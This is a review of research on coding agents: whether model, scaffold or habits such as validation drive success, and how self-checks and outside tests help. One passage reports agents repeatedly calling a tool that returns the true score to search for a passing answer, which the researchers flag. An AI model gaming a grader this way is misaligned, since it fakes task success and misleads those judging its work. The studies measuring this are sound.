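If an agent's habits depend mainly on its model, they should change little from task to task. Mehtiyev and Assunção checked this for six agents, three using SWE-agent and three using OpenHands, by plotting each habit against the number of lines changed in the task's correct patch. The habits stayed almost constant as patch size increased. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about step 9.5. At every patch size, the strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation, and the weak ones spent 12% to 19%.

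A habit that is the same on every task cannot explain why an agent solves some tasks and fails others. It could still help explain why one agent solves more tasks than another, but comparing agents does not separate the habit's effect from those of other differences between the models.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's conclusion that agents apply a fixed strategy whatever the task demands is too strong for the evidence. Patch size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since its correlation with a task's success rate is −0.38. Agents also take more steps on harder tasks, so an agent that spends a constant share of its steps on validation still validates more on those tasks. At a 36% share, it takes about 14 validation steps in a 40-step run and 29 in an 80-step run.

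A model also seems to keep its habits when its scaffold changes. SWE-agent gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives it 5,602, including an eight-phase workflow. But Claude 4 Sonnet took 18.2 validation steps per run in one and 20.0 in the other. The instructions affected the kind of work more than the amount. The model wrote more scripts to reproduce bugs in SWE-agent and ran more searches in OpenHands.

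The most striking exception to the link between validation and success is an agent that combines the Trae scaffold with ByteDance's Doubao model. It solves 78% of the tasks, close to the best result in the study, but validates in only 0.1% of its steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that a strong enough model can write correct patches without testing them repeatedly. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 also rarely writes tests.

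But the Trae agent's checks may take place outside the transcript. *Trae Agent* (2025) describes a system in which separate modules generate candidate patches, discard some and select one. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) adds that Trae runs a project's existing tests when it ranks the candidates, not while it writes them. If the Doubao submission worked this way, a count of steps in the patch-writing transcript would leave out the most important checks. The submission is therefore good evidence that an agent can score highly without frequent validation in the transcript, but weak evidence that it can do so without checking its work.

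Failures on small tasks show more directly that checking cannot make up for poor judgement. Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved need at most ten changed lines in a single file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, edited it in ten, and wrote fixes that passed their own tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where in the program to fix the problem.

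For example, the plotting library Matplotlib had a bug that doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain high-resolution screens. The correct patch changes three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent worked for 61 steps and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that handle display. The agent needed to understand the program better. Rerunning its own tests would not have revealed the mistake, because they were based on the same misunderstanding.

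### The model and the scaffold

Another way to weigh capability is to change the model and the scaffold separately. Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents allow several such comparisons.

| Held fixed | Varied | Success rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Six models | 15.1% to 66.6% | 51.5 |
| OpenHands | Six models | 46.8% to 78.3% | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two scaffolds | 33.6% to 53.0% | 19.4 |
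| Kimi K2 | Two scaffolds | 53.4% to 65.4% | 12.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Three scaffolds | 66.6% to 76.8% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two scaffolds | 78.3% to 79.2% | 0.9 |

Changing the model clearly affects success more than changing the scaffold does. Mehtiyev and Assunção also argue that the scaffold matters less with each model generation, as the gap between scaffolds fell from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 across three Claude models. The 3.8-point gap, for Claude 4 Sonnet, compares only SWE-agent and OpenHands. Including a third scaffold, from the company EPAM, raises it to 10.2 points.

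A larger collection of submissions makes the decline look even less certain. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results up to 99 tasks, or 19.8 points, apart among eight scaffolds running Claude 4 Sonnet on the same benchmark. Even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold on different dates differed by a median of 5.4 points, so gaps of 3.8 and 0.9 points are too small to establish a trend.

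Mehtiyev and Assunção also argue that agents with the same model tend to solve the same tasks. Pairs of agents that shared a model had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for pairs that shared a scaffold. Much of this difference follows from the agents' success rates alone. For example, the strongest and weakest entries using the SWE-agent scaffold solve 66.6% and 15.1% of the tasks, so they can have the same outcome on at most 48.5%.

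The highest agreement figures are also only slightly above what is typical of leading agents. Liu and colleagues found that these agents solve nearly the same tasks. In a typical pair, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one did. If two agents each solve 78% of the benchmark with that much overlap, they have the same outcome on about 90% of tasks. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 93%.

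Bulut's analysis handles differences in success rates better. It builds on Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, who treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. Bulut added a term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pairing − task difficulty

Up to a constant, this describes the chance that an agent solves a given task. Across all 166 submissions, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairings for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their contributions are nearly impossible to separate from those of their scaffolds. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, with 14%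 for the scaffold and 5% for the pairing. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few runs, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks on which many more models and scaffolds overlap, models accounted for 88% of the variance, scaffolds for 8% and pairings for 4%.

These shares depend on which models a study includes. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* ("harness" means scaffold), Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose three models with similar scores and ran each in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Switching the scaffold changed the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, and switching the model changed it by only 2.5 to 5.0.

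The two results are compatible. Bulut's data cover submissions from 2023 to 2026, when models improved enormously, while Zhang and colleagues picked models that differed little and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. The model will probably matter most to a team choosing between an old model and a new one, but a team choosing among current leading models may gain more from the scaffold.

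### A habit can be part of capability

Replacing GPT-4 with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent raises the success rate from 23% to 67%, but it also changes how the agent behaves. The GPT-4 agent spends 13% of its steps on validation, while the Claude 4 Sonnet agent validates much more. The 44-point gain includes any contribution from the better behaviour, so it does not show that behaviour is unimportant.

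Calling a model "capable" usually means only that it succeeds often, and doesn't explain how. A strong model may succeed partly because its training taught it to read the code before editing and to act on test results. In that case, training produces success partly through these habits, so capability and behaviour are not rival explanations. In the Countdown experiments, for example, teaching Llama to backtrack before RL removed most of its disadvantage against Qwen.

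This reply also changes how to interpret a comparison that holds the model fixed. Suppose a model reads the code first in every run, and this habit accounts for half of its successes. Comparing its runs would show no relationship between the habit and success, because the habit never varies. Adjusting for the model removes capability as a confounder, but it also removes any effect of habits that all of a model's runs share.

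How much a habit helps may also depend on the model's skill. An error message from a test helps a model that can understand it and write a valid fix. Suppose a weak model succeeds 20% of the time without a checking habit and 25% with it, while a strong model succeeds 50% of the time without it and 70% with it. Moving from the weak model without the habit to the strong model with it adds 50 percentage points. The habit accounts for 5 of those points if we add it before the skill and 20 if we add it after, so there is no single figure for how much of the gain is due to behaviour.

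Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives the reply some direct support, because their scaffolds changed how the same models worked. The most elaborate scaffold added self-checking at every step, output validation, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. It raised success over the middle scaffold by 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to verification and recovery.

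That attribution is uncertain, since all these features were introduced together and each result comes from two runs of 100 tasks. Kimi's gain amounts to three more successes in 200 attempts. Still, each comparison used the same model throughout, so differences in model capability cannot explain the gains.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's evidence for the model's importance therefore leaves open whether the habits in their data caused success. The view that behaviours are only markers implies that a weak model made to work like a strong one would remain about as weak. Leaderboard submissions cannot test this stronger claim.

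### What Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude

Mehtiyev and Assunção take a position between the two views. They conclude that the model is the main driver of both success and behaviour, and that the order in which an agent reads, edits and validates reliably separates success from failure. The word "driver", which also appears in the paper's subtitle, implies causation. They support the claim about ordering with correlations across agents, without the same-task control that reversed the result for run length.

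They propose monitoring an agent's first ten steps and flagging runs in which it edits too early. A correlation is enough to justify this, because the monitor could save computation even if early editing were merely typical of weak models, although it might then do little more than identify the model. But their advice to build agents that adapt their strategy to the task helps only if changing the strategy changes the outcome.

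They acknowledge that their data are observational and that differences in tools and prompts may still affect the comparisons. Bulut similarly argues that on leaderboards in general, teams choose models and scaffolds together, so none of the estimated effects is causal. The submissions also date from different times, and all the tasks are in Python.

The most important limit is that each agent attempted each task only once. An agent that would solve a task in half of its attempts appears in the data as either a success or a failure, depending on luck. The 9,374 runs therefore contain no case in which the same agent both solved and failed the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção could compare successes with failures while holding the agent or the task constant, but not both.

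## The view that a check helps only when it brings in new information

The third view is that a check helps only when its result can contradict the agent's answer, as a compiler error or a second website can. An agent that only rereads its answer relies on the same knowledge and assumptions that produced it, so on this view it will mostly repeat its mistakes. In a Countdown puzzle, the agent can catch any wrong total by comparing it with the target. The tests used by the agent that misread the Matplotlib bug couldn't reveal its mistake, because they were based on the same misreading.

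This view is plausible only if "new information" includes new computation. Multiplying 8 by 35 again adds no fact about the world, but it can expose a random slip, because the agent is unlikely to make the same slip twice. It cannot expose a mistake the agent would make every time, such as misunderstanding what the task requires. It is therefore more defensible to claim that a check is more useful when it is less likely to repeat the mistakes in the work.

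### Self-correction without outside feedback

The best-known evidence for this view predates today's agents. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without giving them any information about whether the first answer was right.

Accuracy usually fell. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

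Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains reported in earlier studies to information that the model would not normally have. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it revised only its wrong answers. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In another study, the feedback prompt described a writing task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues moved those details into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revising and 75.1 after revising.

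### When a check does more good than harm

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p before a check. The check turns a right answer wrong with probability b and a wrong answer right with probability c. The success rate after the check is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

A check might break 5% of right answers (b = 0.05) and repair 20% of wrong ones (c = 0.2). A weak model that gets 70 of 100 tasks right would then repair 6 of its 30 wrong answers and break 3.5 of its right ones on average, raising its success rate to 72.5%. A strong model that gets 90 right would repair 2 of its 10 wrong answers and break 4.5 of its right ones, lowering its success rate to 87.5%. The same check helps the weak model but hurts the strong one because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to break.

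Gains and losses cancel when p = c/(b + c), which is 80% here. A more reliable check raises that point. The second column of results below assumes an outside test with b = 0.01 and c = 0.5.

| Success before the check | After rereading | After an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Break-even point | 80% | 98% |

Repeating a poor check does not help a strong model either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives that accuracy on a question converges to c/(b + c) over many rounds if b and c stay constant. In the rereading example, each round moves accuracy a quarter of the remaining way to 80%. After three rounds, the weak model has risen from 70% to 75.8%, and the strong one has fallen from 90% to 84.2%.

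### What newer models have changed

Self-correction without feedback no longer generally lowers accuracy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on every benchmark when results are pooled across models, though Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models on two difficult benchmarks. On those two benchmarks, revision still changed a right answer to a wrong one for up to 13.25% of all questions.

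Results for models with downloadable weights are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them on up to three question sets. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. The break-even points below follow from Zhang's counts of repaired and broken answers, which give b and c for particular cases.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Right answers broken (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Break-even | Change in points |
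|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, arithmetic | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 91% | −0.3 |

The smallest model changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 25.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose. On the reading questions, Llama corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did but lost accuracy, because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

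Some of the largest gain may come from answer format rather than reasoning. An accuracy of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic, and Zhang counts a missing answer as wrong. A second attempt that only restates the answer in a readable form would therefore look like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the effects of format and reasoning in small and mid-sized models, and attributes essentially all of the swing between gains and losses to format.

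In practice, b and c also vary with the model and the question. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the strongest of three older models, with 94% accuracy, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the other two repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. A strong model's remaining errors may be the ones it is least able to recognise, but a model with 94% accuracy makes few errors from which to estimate its repair rate.

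Losses also tend to be larger where the first answer was probably right. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233. It lowered scores by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Models that changed a right answer to a wrong one had usually found a problem that did not exist, and when they failed to fix a wrong answer, they had most often repeated it. But rereading caught some errors in formulas and calculations, which would be unexpected under the strictest version of the third view.

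A higher score after reflection can also come from simply trying again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that did not copy those in an existing psychological test. An automatic grader identified the failures, and the models explained and replaced only those, so b was zero by design. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts repeated an earlier kind of fault, compared with 75% expected by chance. Asking for replacements without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflective advice.

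### Asking an agent to verify

Agents can run code and look things up as well as reread their work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested whether asking agents to verify their work makes a difference. They built four scientific tasks around published models, each trained for one scientific field. The agent had a graphics processor, web access and these models, but had to work out which model to use and how to run it.

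In three tasks, the specialist outperforms a general language model:

- estimating the redshift of 20 galaxies, a measure of how far their light has stretched, from images;
- finding promoters, the regions where the reading of a gene begins, among 613 DNA sequences;
- predicting how 300 RNA molecules fold.

The fourth task is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The language model alone scores 96.7% and the specialist scores 67.1%, so the agent should ignore the specialist.

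The researchers tested every combination of five settings: the information in the prompt, the use of written reasoning, the instruction to verify, the time limit and the model. The three models were versions of Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. The researchers ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

The first of the four verification prompts contained no instruction to verify. The second added an instruction for the agent to verify its answer. The third also required the agent to report its evidence and the score it expected. The fourth added that the agent should not submit unless its own verification was convincing.

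On the three tasks where the specialist outperforms the language model, the score is the share of the gap between them that the agent closed. Wiedmann and colleagues measured each setting's effect by subtracting its worst average score from its best and dividing the result by the typical spread among repeated runs.

| Setting | DNA | Redshift | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
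| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification prompt | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The verification prompt came last on every task. Each prompt's average is based on a few hundred completed runs, and four such averages would differ by about 0.1 on this scale by chance. The measured effects are therefore close to what we would expect if the wording made no difference. They were also small for Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.10 to 0.28, though time mattered more than information for that model.

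Information had such a large effect partly because its highest level was a full recipe for the task. On the redshift task, every completed run with the recipe matched the specialist's score.

The prompts also barely changed what the agents did. In a separate analysis of two models across all four tasks, a language model classified how each agent had checked its work. The share of runs that compared results with some reference rose from 19% with the weakest prompt to 22% with the strongest. About three quarters of the runs checked only the format of the answer. Even if every comparison with a reference turned a failing run into a success, a 3-point rise could add at most 3 successes per 100 runs. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction was ineffective, but it provides little evidence about the value of verification itself.

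### A tool that returns the true score

Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two models a tool that scored the current submission against the correct answers. The agent could call it at any time. They repeated every combination of the other settings.

| Model | Gap closed without the tool | Gap closed with the tool | Astronomy accuracy without the tool | Astronomy accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
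| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.2% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 86.5% | 88.9% | 67.7% | 72.1% |

The tool raised the score for both models on every task and roughly tripled the share of runs that used a reference. Some of the increase in reference use is automatic, because calling the tool counts as using a reference. On the three tasks where the specialist is better, the average cost per run rose by 40% to 46%.

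This is probably not a test of checking, because the tool supplies information that an agent would not have in real use, as the correct answers did in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticised. An agent can keep whichever submission scores best, which brings b close to zero. It can also keep adjusting its answers until the score rises, which makes the tool a way to search for the solution.

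The researchers checked for this kind of search and flagged 4.4% of runs. They flagged a run if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of its repeat calls came after it had edited files without running any code. Excluding these runs hardly changed Qwen's result but lowered Step's from 88.9% to 87.8%, which removed almost half of its gain. The rule would miss an agent that reran its code with new settings before each call, even though that is still a search guided by the test answers.

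The gain is best taken as an estimate of what near-perfect feedback could add. A fairer test would score the agent's method on separate examples with known answers. Wiedmann and colleagues mention this as a weaker check that a real system could offer. In the redshift task, the agents could have built such a check themselves, because the task files included 126,907 other galaxies with known redshifts.

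The astronomy questions show that even accurate information may not be enough. About 92% of Qwen's runs on these questions called the tool at least once, yet average accuracy stayed far below the 96.7% that the language model could reach alone. An agent can't tell from a score of about 70% that a different method would do better. In the main experiments, nearly every run had relied on the weaker specialist.

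### Checks that share the agent's mistake

Running a test may not provide new information, because the test may repeat a misreading of the task already present in the work it checks. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured this with small Python functions. Models wrote the functions from short descriptions that left out some requirements. Another model then wrote tests, with or without the full specification. Each condition below used the same number of tests. Hidden tests written by hand identified 30 faulty functions.

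| What the test writer received | Faulty functions caught |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 of 30 |
| The description and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| The description and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Doubling the number of tests in the first condition caught only 3. The test writer's knowledge mattered far more than the number of tests.

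One of the additional tasks was to write durations in a short form. The full specification requires leaving out units that are zero, so one hour is "1h". Without that rule, the test writer assumed the answer should be "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. None of the final functions were correct, whereas all of them were correct with the specification. On three other tasks, tests written without the specification wrongly failed correct code in 33% of checks, which raises the risk of breaking a right answer.

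The test writer had requirements that the code writer never received, so this experiment partly measures the value of knowing those requirements. As with the fuller feedback prompt in 2023, including them in the original request might have prevented many of the errors. But the comparison does separate the effect of information from the effect of testing. Rereading the code without tests had no consistent benefit. The share of correct functions fell from 38% to 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from 38% to 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and stayed at 54% for Opus 4.8.

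Models may also be especially poor at rejecting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjustment for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in programs that agents write to grade solutions. Of 16 graders that imposed an unjustified requirement, eight had passed self-tests that used only solutions already meeting it, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the fault.

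For command-line agents, a passed check is weak evidence of success. Luo and colleagues found that, on average across ten agents, 32% of first complete solutions were correct, compared with 52% of those whose first checks revealed no error. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those. *EGSS* (2026) reports that agents tested their own patches in 440 of 500 software-repair runs, and that 157 of those runs still ended with a wrong patch.

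Success nevertheless rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. This fits the idea that outside evidence is useful, but Luo and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones that could not run anything. An agent that expects to test its work may also write a rougher first version. Stronger models repaired a larger share of the errors their checks exposed, with GPT-5.5 repairing 75% and the small Qwen3.5-9B repairing 24%. The arithmetic above held b and c fixed, but c can rise with capability when an agent has outside evidence.

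Outside evidence can also be wrong. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, altered websites so that some requests appeared to succeed although the server had saved nothing. Six agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this change. To notice the problem, an agent had to reload the saved data instead of trusting the success message. Tests written by models can also reject correct work. *Veritas* (2026) reports that model-written graders for command-line tasks accepted only 30% to 52% of correct reference solutions, though some of the rest received no verdict. A value of b as low as 0.01 is therefore hard for an outside test to reach, and an agent cannot assume it.

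### Questions that divide the three views

The three views lead to different predictions for matched comparisons, interventions and training.

| Question | Behaviours cause success | Behaviours mark strong models and easy tasks | The effect depends on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link with success survive when the agent and task are the same? | Yes | No | Mainly for checks that can contradict the agent |
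| Does adding or removing the behaviour change the outcome? | Yes | No | Yes, if it changes what the agent learns |
| Does training the behaviour into a model help? | Yes | Only through other things the model learns | Yes, if the model learns what evidence to seek and how to use it |

A matched comparison can still mislead, because a run that is going well may leave more time for checking. An intervention must change the behaviour, which the verification prompts in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment hardly did. An average effect near zero would not rule out the third view, since the same check can help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. Researchers could test that view directly by hiding the results of an agent's checks, as in the Coq example with the hidden error message. If success fell as far as it does without the checks, the benefit would have come from the information.

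## What remains when the same agent is compared on the same task

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, the link between run length and failure reversed depending on whether they held the agent or the task fixed. Researchers can hold both fixed by having one agent attempt the same task several times, and such attempts often end differently. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent ten attempts at each task on a benchmark of desktop computing. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on roughly 42% it both succeeded and failed. Neither the model's overall strength nor the task's difficulty can explain why some attempts at the same task succeeded and others failed.

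### How the comparison works

Researchers pair each successful run on a task with each failed run on it and count how often the two differ in a given behaviour. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Runs A, B and C succeed, D and E fail, and the agent runs a test early in A, B and D. The three successes and two failures make six pairs.

| | D (failed, tested early) | E (failed, no early test) |
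|---|---|---|
| A (succeeded, tested early) | No difference | Only the success tested |
| B (succeeded, tested early) | No difference | Only the success tested |
| C (succeeded, no early test) | Only the failure tested | No difference |

In three of the six pairs, only one of the two runs tested early, and in two of those three it was the successful run. The score is 67% if we drop the ties and 58% (3.5 out of 6) if we count each tie as half a point. Chance is 50% under both rules. Researchers then add up the pairs from all tasks.

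When runs from different tasks are compared, a failure predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Django bugs. An agent fixed one bug in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate ranks 90% of all success–failure pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Within either task it gets exactly 50%, because every run has the same score.

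This comparison uses only tasks with mixed outcomes, so it provides no evidence about tasks that the agent always solves or always fails.

### The CoderForge transcripts

The largest analysis of this kind is *We Analyzed 413,000 AI Agent Traces* (Li and Gonzalez, March 2026), a blog post about CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of software-repair runs. Its total of 413,278 transcripts includes every successful run twice, because one part of the collection is a filtered copy of the successes. Together AI's release notes, *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), list 258,134 distinct runs. Together AI generated all of them with one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the OpenHands scaffold, so any two runs on the same task come from the same agent.

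The main part of the collection has 77,169 runs on 9,764 tasks, with about eight attempts at each. On 3,381 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Li and Gonzalez tested more than 30 hypotheses about behaviour, some proposed by an AI model. They kept a behaviour only if it was linked to success across all runs and also correctly distinguished the successful run from the failed one in more than 55% of same-task pairs, excluding ties.

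Most behaviours failed the second test. When Li and Gonzalez randomly paired successful and failed runs from different tasks, the failed run had used more shell commands in 70% of pairs. The figure was 53% when both runs were on the same task, so heavy command use was mostly a sign of a hard task.

Six behaviours survived, all measured over the first 30% of the run. The post sets out five of them.

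| Behaviour in the first 30% of the run | More common in | Pairs sorted correctly | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40% of commands were tests | Failures | 56.3% | 12,286 |
| More than 20% of commands were tests | Successes | 56.7% | 10,736 |
| More than five commands were not tests | Failures | 57.5% | 11,369 |
| The agent repeated an identical command | Failures | 59.6% | 6,510 |
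| The agent edited three or more files | Failures | 63.7% | 2,428 |

The top three rows all describe the balance between testing and other work, so they are closer to one finding than to three. The result for edits rises with the number of files, from 58.0% for two or more to 71.4% for five or more, though only 322 pairs differed on the five-file measure.

These scores look stronger than they are because they leave out ties, the pairs in which both attempts behaved the same way. With about eight attempts per task, a task with mixed outcomes yields at least seven pairs of one success and one failure, so the 3,381 tasks should yield roughly 23,000 pairs or more. At most about a tenth of those pairs differ in whether the agent edited three or more files early. If each tie counted as half a point, editing that many files early would score about 51%, and early testing about 53%. Editing many files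 early is a fairly good warning sign when it happens, but it explains few of the failures.

Two studies from October 2026 also suggest that early behaviour is a poor predictor of whether a run succeeds. Both used 67,074 runs by the same model, in a slightly newer version of OpenHands, on tasks from the same source as the main CoderForge runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built predictors from message length, error messages, repetition, tool variety and the text itself. Within a task, these predictors scored between 49% and 50% at every point tested, from two to 20 turns into a run.

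*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 18 counts from each transcript, including test runs, edits, repeated commands and files inspected. These counts scored 50% after 20,000 tokens, 54% after 40,000 and 56% after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. By 20,000 tokens the agent had already run a test in 87.5% of the active runs, so having tested could not distinguish many of them. Even at the end of a run, sorting pairs by the share of the correct patch's locations that the agent had edited was right for only 62% of them.

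Early behaviour may reveal more about weaker agents. In a separate collection covering 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task score of 83% for the weakest model but 44% and 49% for the two strongest. The models differ in many ways besides strength, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that warning signs found in Qwen3-Coder apply to newer agents.

### Longer runs and measurement windows

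The first 30% of a run contains more steps when the run is longer. In the main CoderForge runs, failures averaged 72.0 steps and successes 56.2, so 30% is about 22 steps in an average failure and 17 in an average success. The agent therefore has more steps in a failed run in which to repeat a command or edit a third file, even if it does so at the same rate. The difference in length is probably smaller within a single task, but it may still affect these scores somewhat.

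Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this problem when they rebuilt a published failure predictor. It scored 63% when given the first quarter of each run, but 57% when given a similar but fixed number of turns. Predicting from the run's final length alone, which is unknown while the agent is working, scored 61%. Proportions, such as the share of commands that are tests, should be less affected than counts.

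Length also complicates the results for the behaviours that Li and Gonzalez expected to be more common in successful runs but found to be more common in failed ones.

| Behaviour | Pairs in which the success had it |
|---|---|
| Viewing a file before editing it | 48.2% |
| Searching the code before editing | 47.5% |
| Testing between consecutive edits | 44.9% |
| Making the first edit within 15% of the run | 42.8% |
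| Making many edits relative to file views | 42.3% |

Li and Gonzalez explain that a failing agent goes through more rounds of searching, editing and testing, which gives careful-looking patterns more chances to appear. The agent tests between edits because its earlier edits did not work, which is another case of reverse influence. The result therefore gives little support to their advice against making agents search or view files before editing. The scores for searching and viewing are also close enough to 50% to count as neutral by Li and Gonzalez's own standard, since elsewhere they call a score of 47.7% "essentially neutral".

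Their advice to tell agents to run the tests before changing any code has a different problem. Together AI's prompt already told the agent to run the existing tests first, then search for the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix the code and test again. The agent ran a test before its first edit in 91.4% of successful runs and 86.3% of failed ones. This comparison is partly between runs where the agent followed the prompt closely and runs where it didn't, and an agent that skips the early test may depart from the prompt in other ways too.

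### Thirty hypotheses and two sample sizes

Li and Gonzalez first ran their analysis on 2,000 transcripts, and several of the results changed when they used the full collection.

| Behaviour | Score with 2,000 transcripts | Score at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before installing dependencies | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| Long initial reasoning | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| Few early tests | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Repeating an identical command | 52.3% | 59.6% |
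| Many early commands that are not tests | 48.8% | 57.5% |

Testing before installing dependencies would have been the main finding of the smaller study. At full scale it fell below the 55% threshold.

Chance would produce swings of this size. If the 2,000 runs were eight attempts at each of 250 tasks, about 87 tasks would have had mixed outcomes. Pairs from the same task share runs, so they are not independent. In the worst case, each task counts as a single observation and the margin of error is about 10 points either way. With 3,381 tasks, the same calculation gives a margin of less than 2 points.

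Testing many hypotheses makes a small sample even less reliable. If 30 behaviours had no link with success and their results were independent, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag at least one 79% of the time. The 55% threshold would not help much with 87 tasks, because about five of the 30 would pass it by luck. Luck also tends to inflate the scores of the behaviours that pass, so those scores tend to fall in a larger sample.

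A common remedy is the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, the next below 0.05/29, and so on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied it to their own results. In one collection, the score after five turns had a p-value of 0.027, which would be significant on its own but was not significant after the correction.

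Li and Gonzalez describe no such correction, but they hardly need one at full scale, because a behaviour unrelated to success would almost never reach 55% by chance across thousands of tasks. Edits to three or more files also scored between 58% and 63% in all three parts of the collection. The surviving links are therefore probably real for this agent, but more transcripts cannot show whether the behaviours caused the outcomes.

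### Runs that diverge before the behaviour appears

A causal comparison needs two runs that are identical up to the behaviour, but two attempts by the same agent at the same task soon diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by giving coding agents ten attempts at each task under each setting. Attempts at the same task often differed within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Outcomes varied even at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely token.

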